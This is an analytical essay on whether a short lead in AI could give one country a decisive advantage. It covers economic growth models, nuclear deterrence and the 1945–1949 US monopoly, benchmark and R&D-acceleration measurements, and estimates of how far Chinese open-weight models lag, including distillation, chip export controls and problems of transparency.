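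A commenter in the online discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks and spying to fall sharply once AI systems replace human researchers, because no human would then hold the important secrets. For now, theft is hard to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, and only level five would reliably keep out the best-resourced states. A rival that steals a finished model still needs the chips and skills to use it, so theft shortens its lag but may not remove it.

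A narrow lead can also be dangerous. Kaj Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* (2016) that slow growth in AI capability does not rule out a decisive advantage. An AI might only have to cross a threshold in one crucial field, such as cyberwarfare, which it could do through gradual progress.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks AGI could make growth speed up continuously, because extra output would pay for more AI and robot workers, which would produce still more output. He illustrates this with the equation

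Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting size of the economy and k sets how strongly size feeds growth.

Suppose one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, with k = 0.01 and time in years. After 25 years they reach 4 and 1.3, so the larger is three times the size of the smaller. After 40 years they reach 10 and 1.7, a ratio of six. The smaller economy follows the same path exactly 50 years behind, so the lag is again constant while the gap grows. The equation gives infinite output for the larger economy at year 50, so it can describe only part of any real path.

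Trade complicates the argument because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, and the other three-quarters would outgrow it if everyone else traded with each other. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks reaching that share is plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

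The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy inventions without having to discover them. The factories and workers that AI would direct are also spread around the world. American companies would want to sell to them, and each sale would spread the technology. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Such an effort would cost income and conflict with many American values.

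### Decisive economic advantage

Sytsma tries to identify when a temporary lead becomes permanent. A "decisive economic advantage" exists when a lead reinforces itself, so that gaps in productivity and income widen until the follower cannot restore the balance on its own. In Sytsma's model of two economies, the leader can be ahead in the quality of its AI, how widely it uses AI, and hardware. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. The extra income also pays for more hardware.

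When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, the central part of the model reduces to two equations. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale:

dx/dt = −ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx − bz.

The terms a and b are the rates at which each gap would close by itself through copying and catch-up. The term β measures how strongly wider use improves quality, and ρ measures how strongly better quality widens use. If a and b are positive, the gaps grow when βρ exceeds ab.

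For example, if a and b are both 0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years without the other. If the two gaps start out equal, they shrink by about 10 percent a year when β and ρ are both 0.1, and grow by about 10 percent a year when β and ρ are both 0.3. A leader can therefore pull away through many small improvements, even if rivals copy it and its AI does not directly speed up AI research.

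A hardware shortage can slow this process, but it can also protect the leader. If extra income lets the leader build chips and data centers faster than its rival can, the shortage holds the rival back more.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. When investment responded quickly, the economies converged in about 20 percent of runs after a three-month head start and about 22 percent after a 24-month one. The length of the lead hardly affected convergence because the strength of the feedback determines whether a gap grows. But with the longer lead, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 62 percent of runs, up from 46 percent with the shorter one.

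These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. Five-eighths of the range for a is negative, and a negative a means that a lead in AI quality directly increases itself. Runs with a negative a account for 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. Even when a is positive, the ranges favor divergence, because the product ab can be at most about 0.11 while βρ averages 0.25. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader ended up only about 30 percent richer on average. Sytsma notes that if catch-up became stronger as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but would stop growing.

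Even when AI directly accelerated its own improvement, the hundredfold gap took an average of about ten years to appear. Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader became five times as rich. A medium-strength effort to obstruct the leader's research and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of the cases without self-accelerating AI, but in only 6 percent of the cases with it. Acting earlier worked better, which is worrying for stability because a follower that believed this analysis would have a reason to act before the gap became large.

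### From capability to military power

None of these calculations shows that a more capable AI, or a richer economy, can defeat a nuclear-armed rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give level 30 against level 15 as an example of a decisive lead, but they do not define the levels. If each level were a doubling of capability, a leader four months ahead would have to double its capability about every eight days to lead by 15 levels.

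They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023), who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that countries can quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, which factories take time to build. Slow progress in robotics would prolong the delay. This is a strong reason to expect a short lead in drones or missile defense to expire before it is useful, but a weaker one in cyber operations, where a country may need little new equipment.

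James Fearon goes further in his 2025 chapter for Perry World House and RAND, arguing that AGI would not let a country take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state. To escape nuclear deterrence, the country would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense, and he thinks it is unlikely to get either.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could give a leader a reliable estimate of success. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a country could smuggle nuclear weapons across a border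 or deliver them by underwater drone.

His argument also implies limits on what economic dominance can achieve. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by much richer countries. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail over the stronger one.

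Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident that deterrence will hold. They think AI could help locate submarines and missiles, and that fast autonomous weapons could attack command systems or nuclear weapons. Fearon's countermeasures would address much of this, but several take time to build. If the leading country got better at finding submarines within months and the defender needed years to adapt, deterrence could weaken in the meantime. Fearon accepts that a country might improve its chances in a first strike, and that rivals' efforts to restore deterrence could create new dangers.

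He also makes an exception for conflicts over less vital territory. AI that disabled an enemy's communications while protecting the attacker's own could greatly help a conventional attack, at least briefly. China, for example, might use better targeting against American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A short lead could therefore matter in a regional war even if it threatened neither country's survival.

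Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders may believe otherwise. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same collection, warn that a state might attack because it wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Fearon considers a deliberate first strike unlikely and worries more about each side fearing the other's strike during an intense crisis.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

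The United States once had a much clearer lead in nuclear weapons than any AI developer has in AI today. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. The United States did not use those four years to disarm the Soviet Union or stop its nuclear program.

One reason is that it had few bombs for most of the period. Declassified US government figures give these totals:

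| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

The United States built about 70 percent of its 1949 atomic arsenal during that year and had only a few dozen bombers that could carry the weapons. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe, from which the United States had withdrawn most of its troops.

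American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Political and moral objections mattered too. The public was tired of war, and President Truman rejected preventive war.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years but spent most of that time building enough weapons to matter, so even a long lead can leave little time to use it. AI could follow the same pattern where its military use depends on factories. Software is different because a developer can run many copies of a new system as soon as it has the computers.

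The case is only partly reassuring about restraint. The American advantage continued after 1949 because the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs at first. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that American officials took preventive war more seriously in the early 1950s, as they saw their superiority slipping away, although they did not act on the idea.

### What the winner does next

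The essayist Gwern Branwen asks supporters of an AI race what they would do after winning it. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, he imagines that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. China now knows that AGI is possible, can copy or steal much of the method, and begins an emergency program. The United States could sabotage that program, bomb it, share the technology, or just enjoy a year of rapid growth before China catches up. If the United States won't do anything to make its lead last, Gwern sees little point in having raced. He considers it unserious to plan on asking the AGI for a solution, because it may only suggest options the government has already refused.

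His question is hardest for those who think a lead of months would be decisive, since they need a plan that works within those months. Outgrowing China is the most peaceful option, but it would probably take years, and Davidson does not consider whether other countries would use force to prevent it. The faster options are mostly acts of war or close to it, and a government that refused them could reach AGI first and still lose its lead.

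## Measurements of whether AI progress is gradual and visible

The optimistic argument assumes that AI systems improve in small steps and that outsiders can see each step. Measurements support the first assumption better than the second. A company could improve its models a little every week but release nothing for months, and its rivals would then face all of that progress at once.

### A steady overall trend

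No single test can track AI for long, because models soon reach its maximum score. Epoch AI, a research organization, therefore combines more than three dozen tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model needs at least four test scores to be included. Epoch works out how hard each test is by comparing models that were given several of the same tests, and a statistical fit then gives every model one overall score. The index's units are arbitrary, as Globaia explains alongside its charts. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

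Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, Epoch AI dates the faster trend from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and describes it as a straight line rising 14 points a year.

Most steps along this line are small. Eleven models set a new record between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. None beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the current rate. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, about 4.5 points above Fable 5, or roughly four months of progress. Steps of this size are hard to distinguish from measurement error. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the eleven, is about six points wide.

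The arrival of reasoning models was a much bigger step. The record rose from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, a gain that would have taken about 19 months at the earlier pace. Extrapolating the old trend would not have predicted it. Progress since 2024 has been gradual, but it began with this abrupt change of method.

### Sudden gains on single tests

Scores on some benchmarks have risen far more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent when the test launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the standard harness (the software that manages a model's memory and actions). Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same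 day with a different harness that used features designed by OpenAI.

A smooth index is compatible with sudden jumps like these because a model's score on a single test tends to follow an S-shaped curve as its general ability rises. Suppose each index point doubles the odds of solving a puzzle (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). At 14 points a year, the index rises seven points in six months, which multiplies the odds by 128. A score would take six months to rise from almost zero to 0.5 percent, but would reach about 39 percent six months later and about 99 percent six months after that. The doubling is an invented figure, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose faster than it implies.

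Averaging scores also hides a large gain in one skill. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 percent and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 64.9 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The same upgrade raised the score on a programming benchmark by less than 14 percentage points.

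For a rival concerned with broad economic competition, the average is a better guide than any single skill. A government worried about a disabling cyberattack cares more about a few skills, any of which could improve sharply within months. The index might still provide some warning, because Epoch finds that it predicts scores on individual benchmarks well, but only for skills that someone tests and reports.

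### AI that speeds up AI research

Gradual progress could end if AI systems greatly accelerated the development of their successors. AI companies already publish measures of how much research their systems do. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, although its own models did the rating. OpenAI also announced in September that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

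Such figures measure the share of work AI does, not how much it speeds up the whole project. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would run only about 1.35 times as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct outside evidence on the speed of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capability index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

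METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the current speedup to AI use but called that share very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely contributed fully autonomously.

The estimate may be too high because the index relies on tasks that are easy to check, and progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already reported that people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points.

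The quantity of code is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had AI coding agents, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, according to The Decoder. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase still implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

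In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd doubted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that these productivity gains were enough to speed up progress much. He noted that outside estimates placed Anthropic's then-new Mythos model on the existing trend of Epoch's index. After METR's report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a more dramatic forecast by Todd in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Extrapolating Anthropic's figures, Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of the year.

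A doubling in the speed of progress could be a one-time gain or the start of a feedback loop. Suppose that every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, doubles the speed again. Anthropic made the last two years' worth in one year, so it would make the next two in six months and the two after that in three months. Progress would still be continuous, but the lead over a follower six months behind would grow from one year of old-rate progress to two by the end of the first six months.

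METR saw no evidence that shortages of ideas, computing power or data would block further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this assessment, which it had revised several times as it received more information. A single doubling at one company is too little evidence to establish a feedback loop, but it weakens any argument that assumes the current pace will last.

### What outsiders can see

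The best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. It grew from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. Finding the length at which a model fails half the time requires enough tasks that are hard for it, and longer tasks are expensive to create and to time with human experts. A result of "at least 16 hours" is therefore compatible with either a steady trend or a large jump.

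Outsiders also cannot test a model they have no access to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz identifies in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* as a variant of Model 3. The public frontier was still one model behind the private one, because Anthropic already had Model 4, on which METR based its estimate of the acceleration.

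Releasing a model does not make all its abilities visible either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for Mythos. A foreign government can easily measure Fable's general ability but may have to guess what the underlying model can do in the fields that worry it most.

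Anthropic's acceleration was faintly visible in public scores. In Epoch's table, the company's leading models gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025. From then to summer 2026 they gained 18 to 22 points a year, depending on whether the comparison ends with Fable 5 in June or Opus 5 in July. The overall frontier did not accelerate in the same way because Anthropic had started behind OpenAI. An attentive rival could have suspected a change but could not have distinguished a lasting acceleration from one unusually strong model.

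Anthropic's official account was less informative. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup of its research below a factor of two, but in a private version it said a speedup above two was plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

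A rival that is unsure how capable other developers' AI systems are might relax because it sees only the released models. That would delay its response and make restraint harder to enforce. It might instead imagine a secret system far stronger than anything that exists, which could make it panic.

### Would a faster race be clearer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps considers this ambiguity the main danger. In her chapter for Perry World House and RAND, she argues that governments are most likely to miscalculate during a long period in which everyone expects AGI but no government knows how close its rivals are. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the period, and AGI itself might then help leaders forecast how an adversary would react to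 sanctions or a blockade.

Kreps's conclusion depends on transparency as well as speed. She assumes that governments and competing companies can follow progress through published evaluations, the amount of computing power in use and companies' disclosures about their models. In Anthropic's case in 2026, the public evaluation understated the acceleration, and the best models were not public. Tracking the computing power used for training would probably have missed the acceleration too, since faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

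If the delay in disclosure stays the same, faster progress also leaves more hidden at any given moment. If outsiders always learned about progress three months late, they would be unaware of 3.5 index points at a pace of 14 points a year, and of seven at 28 points a year. Doubling the speed therefore halves the length of the ambiguous period but doubles the amount hidden during it. A faster race becomes clearer at any given moment only if the delay shrinks by a larger factor than progress speeds up.

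METR's investigation shows that a company can give outsiders much more information than it publishes. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Kreps anticipates this problem, describing transparency as a prisoner's dilemma in which an open competitor may lose to a secretive one.

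Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, sees speed itself as the danger because competitors cut corners on safety. He notes that companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. Releasing models quickly narrows the gap between the public and private frontiers, which helps with Kreps's problem, but leaves less time for testing. The two also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to outperform people at almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to right, the ambiguous period will be short, and governments will have little time to build the transparency her proposal needs.

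### From test scores to power

A government that knew its rival's exact benchmark scores would still be unsure how strong the rival was. Index points have no natural zero, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. For the same reason, the index cannot be used to calculate a doubling time, which is needed to work out how large an advantage a given lag produces. Time horizons do have a natural unit, but they can no longer be measured for the best models.

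Models can also do better on well-specified tasks than on practical ones. In an exercise described in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report produced in this or earlier exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Military power also depends on things these tests do not measure. A high score on a simulated robot is weak evidence of how many robots a country can build or whether they would work under attack. The result of a cyber operation depends on the target's defenses, which the attacker may not know and the defender can change. Armed forces also have reasons to keep their most relevant tests secret, so the public may have the least information about the capabilities that would matter most in a crisis.

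## Measurements of how quickly followers catch up

Rivals can cancel out each other's advances only if they catch up quickly. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the leading followers two to ten months behind, depending on what the evaluators tested and how they calculated the lag. Most of these estimates concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so analysts often treat the open-weight lag as China's lag. The two can differ because some Chinese companies also sell closed models, and any developer may have better models that it has not released.

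### Estimates of the lag

The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI and two government testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested two Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and reported on GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

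| Evaluator | Follower | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since January 2023 | General | Three months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | Four months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About eight months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General and cyber | About six months overall, four on cyber |
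| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | Four to seven months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | Six to seven months |

Epoch's estimate of the lag is four months and CAISI's is eight, partly because of how the lag is counted. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results, and it counts the models as tied if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. If the open model's score must be higher than the other model's, the average lag rises from four months to six.

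How far behind a follower appears depends on the date from which the lag is counted. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, just above the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5's score had remained close to the record until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, in November 2025. Kimi was therefore more than eight months behind if the lag is counted from GPT-5's release, but five months behind if it is counted from Gemini 3 Pro's. CAISI counts from the older model's release, and it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro also matched GPT-5.

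Epoch also found that scores on the same day differed by an average of 8 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is almost seven months of progress, so the four-month figure is best read as a lower estimate of the general lag.

AISI tested only cyber skills. Each model attempted 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But GLM-5.2 had not matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, which made two of the largest jumps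 AISI has recorded. Epoch's later estimate of six to seven months comes from different tests, so it doesn't show whether the gap has widened again.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) then jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running code of its own choosing, which the leading American models achieved about 20 times.

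### How tests and secrecy distort the figures

A week before that assessment, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding, which means programming the parts of a website that users see. Both results can be correct, because a model may lead in one skill and trail badly in another.

Developers can also choose flattering tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI found a gap of about eight months on nine benchmarks, two of them private, that it had chosen before seeing any results. V4 Pro scored 97 percent to GPT-5.5's 100 on one mathematics contest, but 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private programming test. Easy tests don't distinguish between strong models, and companies can train their models toward the style of a public test.

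Private tests generally show a larger gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also found that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and poor hosting can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's model itself and checking that it could reproduce one of the company's published results.

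Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is a poor measure of how many months behind the followers are. In The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence puts the American lead at a record low of 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The 3 percent figure comes from scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on a single benchmark, LiveBench. On a test that is fairly easy for most leading models, a 3 percent gap could represent several months of progress.

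Unreleased models add another bias, which Epoch acknowledges. The true lag between two laboratories is the public lag, plus the time the leader holds its models back, minus the time the follower holds back its own. If the public lag is four months, the leader waits three months before release and the follower waits one, the true lag is six months. American companies probably have more reason to wait, since they restrict their strongest cyber models, but nobody outside the Chinese companies knows what models they have yet to release.

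Even a correctly measured lag does not show how far apart two systems' capabilities are today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched an American model only 3.4 months older, but on the same index GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best American model then available scored 60. In CAISI's May evaluation, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

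### How followers catch up

Publication is the oldest way for followers to catch up. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. But copying a published design still takes time. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that no open model matched it on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, for more than a year. The largest version of Llama 3, from the American company Meta, was the first to do so.

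Open weights let a follower start from a finished model. Arbel and Tokson recount that DeepSeek built smaller versions of its reasoning model R1 on top of Llama, and that Meta's engineers reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. A leader can therefore also learn from its followers.

A release can also help rivals without revealing any method, because it proves that a method exists. OpenAI's o1 showed that reasoning models could be built, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 also made the contest depend less on chips and capital, which had given America much of its lead, and more on clever training methods, which Chinese laboratories could invent themselves.

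The four-month gap probably overstates how fast DeepSeek could have copied o1 from scratch. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had already published the training algorithm it later used for R1. R1 also did not fully catch up on WeirdML, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work. The episode is good evidence that a prepared rival can respond within months, but weaker evidence of how quickly a country that has done no similar research could respond.

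Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, spares the follower much of the trial and error that the leader went through. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to the Chinese company MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

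These figures come from an American competitor, and several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The number of questions also doesn't show how much the copying improved their models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accuses Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and suggests that Kimi K3's poor cyber results fit the accusation. They might, because Anthropic's public models refuse many hacking requests, so copying them would teach a model little about hacking. But the results would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into cyber skills.

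Hiring moves knowledge that nobody has written down, but recruits from American laboratories do not seem to explain DeepSeek's success. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China.

Theft can save even more time, though the public evidence is sparse. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for Chinese companies. The files concerned Google's AI chips and supercomputers, not a finished model. Arbel and Tokson expect much more espionage if governments begin to race in earnest, because models, which sit in private companies' networked data centers, are easier to steal than nuclear secrets.

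### Chips and export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The rules have changed several times. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading chip designer, sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its best. Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia.

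By late 2026 the US government was closing that second route. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had postponed releases because it could not get enough chips. Data centers in the region reportedly had spare capacity that they could no longer rent to Chinese customers. American companies were also improving their defenses against distillation and hiding more of their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result.

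That is a forecast, and Bloomberg Intelligence drew almost the opposite conclusion in October, when it questioned whether export controls were working at all. Neither position has strong support yet. Laboratories train models months before releasing them, so models released in autumn 2026 provide little evidence about the effect of restrictions imposed that season.

The shortage of chips has so far not stopped followers from reproducing older results. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, while GPT-5 took perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵, a figure Epoch labels speculative. If both numbers are right, DeepSeek matched GPT-5 eight months later with about a seventh of the computation. Better training methods and the leader's example reduce the computation a follower needs, but they may not reduce the computation needed to reach a new result first, which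 China would have to do to take the lead.

DeepSeek is also adapting its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If Huawei can make enough good chips, American export controls will become much less effective. If it can't, the chip shortage will matter more as models grow.

### Technologies that resist copying

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make the best-known case that copying advanced weapons has become harder. They challenge the idea that a latecomer can skip the work of invention. As weapons became more complex, they argue, the knowledge needed to build them came to lie in the experience of large organizations rather than in blueprints. A stolen design doesn't include what engineers learned from years of failed tests about making the parts work together. A country also needs advanced industry and skilled engineers before it can use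 what it steals.

Their main modern example is China's J-20 stealth fighter. China had access to foreign technology and, by many accounts, to stolen American designs, but it still struggled to match the American F-22, especially its engines. The United States put its first stealth aircraft into service in 1983, and the J-20 followed in 2017. Secrecy alone cannot explain the delay. To predict how an aircraft reflects radar, American engineers used mathematics that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in the 1960s. The Soviet Union never put a stealth aircraft into service, even though it had the theory first.

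Extreme ultraviolet lithography fits the same pattern. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, which depend on thousands of specialist suppliers and extremely precise mirrors. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. Hiring those engineers helped China build the prototype but did not give it the full supply chain.

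A trained AI model is different because it is a file. Someone who steals it can run it on suitable computers without knowing how it was trained, whereas someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to work out how to build it. The lags measured for models support this view, since they last months, much less than the lags in stealth or lithography. But Gilli and Gilli's argument still applies to the chips on which models run. It also applies to weapons that combine AI with sensors, communications and aircraft, because software that works only as part of a complicated machine is much harder to copy than software that works on its own. Gilli and Gilli count software among the things that make modern fighters hard to copy.

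### Whether catching up calms the rivalry

Fast copying makes a short lead less valuable, which is the main reason optimists expect competition to stay manageable. But fast copying also discourages investment. Sullivan and Feldman expect that many companies would fail if competitors could reproduce their breakthroughs before those companies had earned back the cost.

Commercial experience in 2026 gives this argument only limited support. According to Cloutier and colleagues, coding and similar tasks pushed Anthropic's annual revenue past $65 billion, even though open models a few months behind were much cheaper. Many customers evidently pay a high price to have the best model now. A temporary lead can therefore be worth racing for, as long as the leader can replace it with another.

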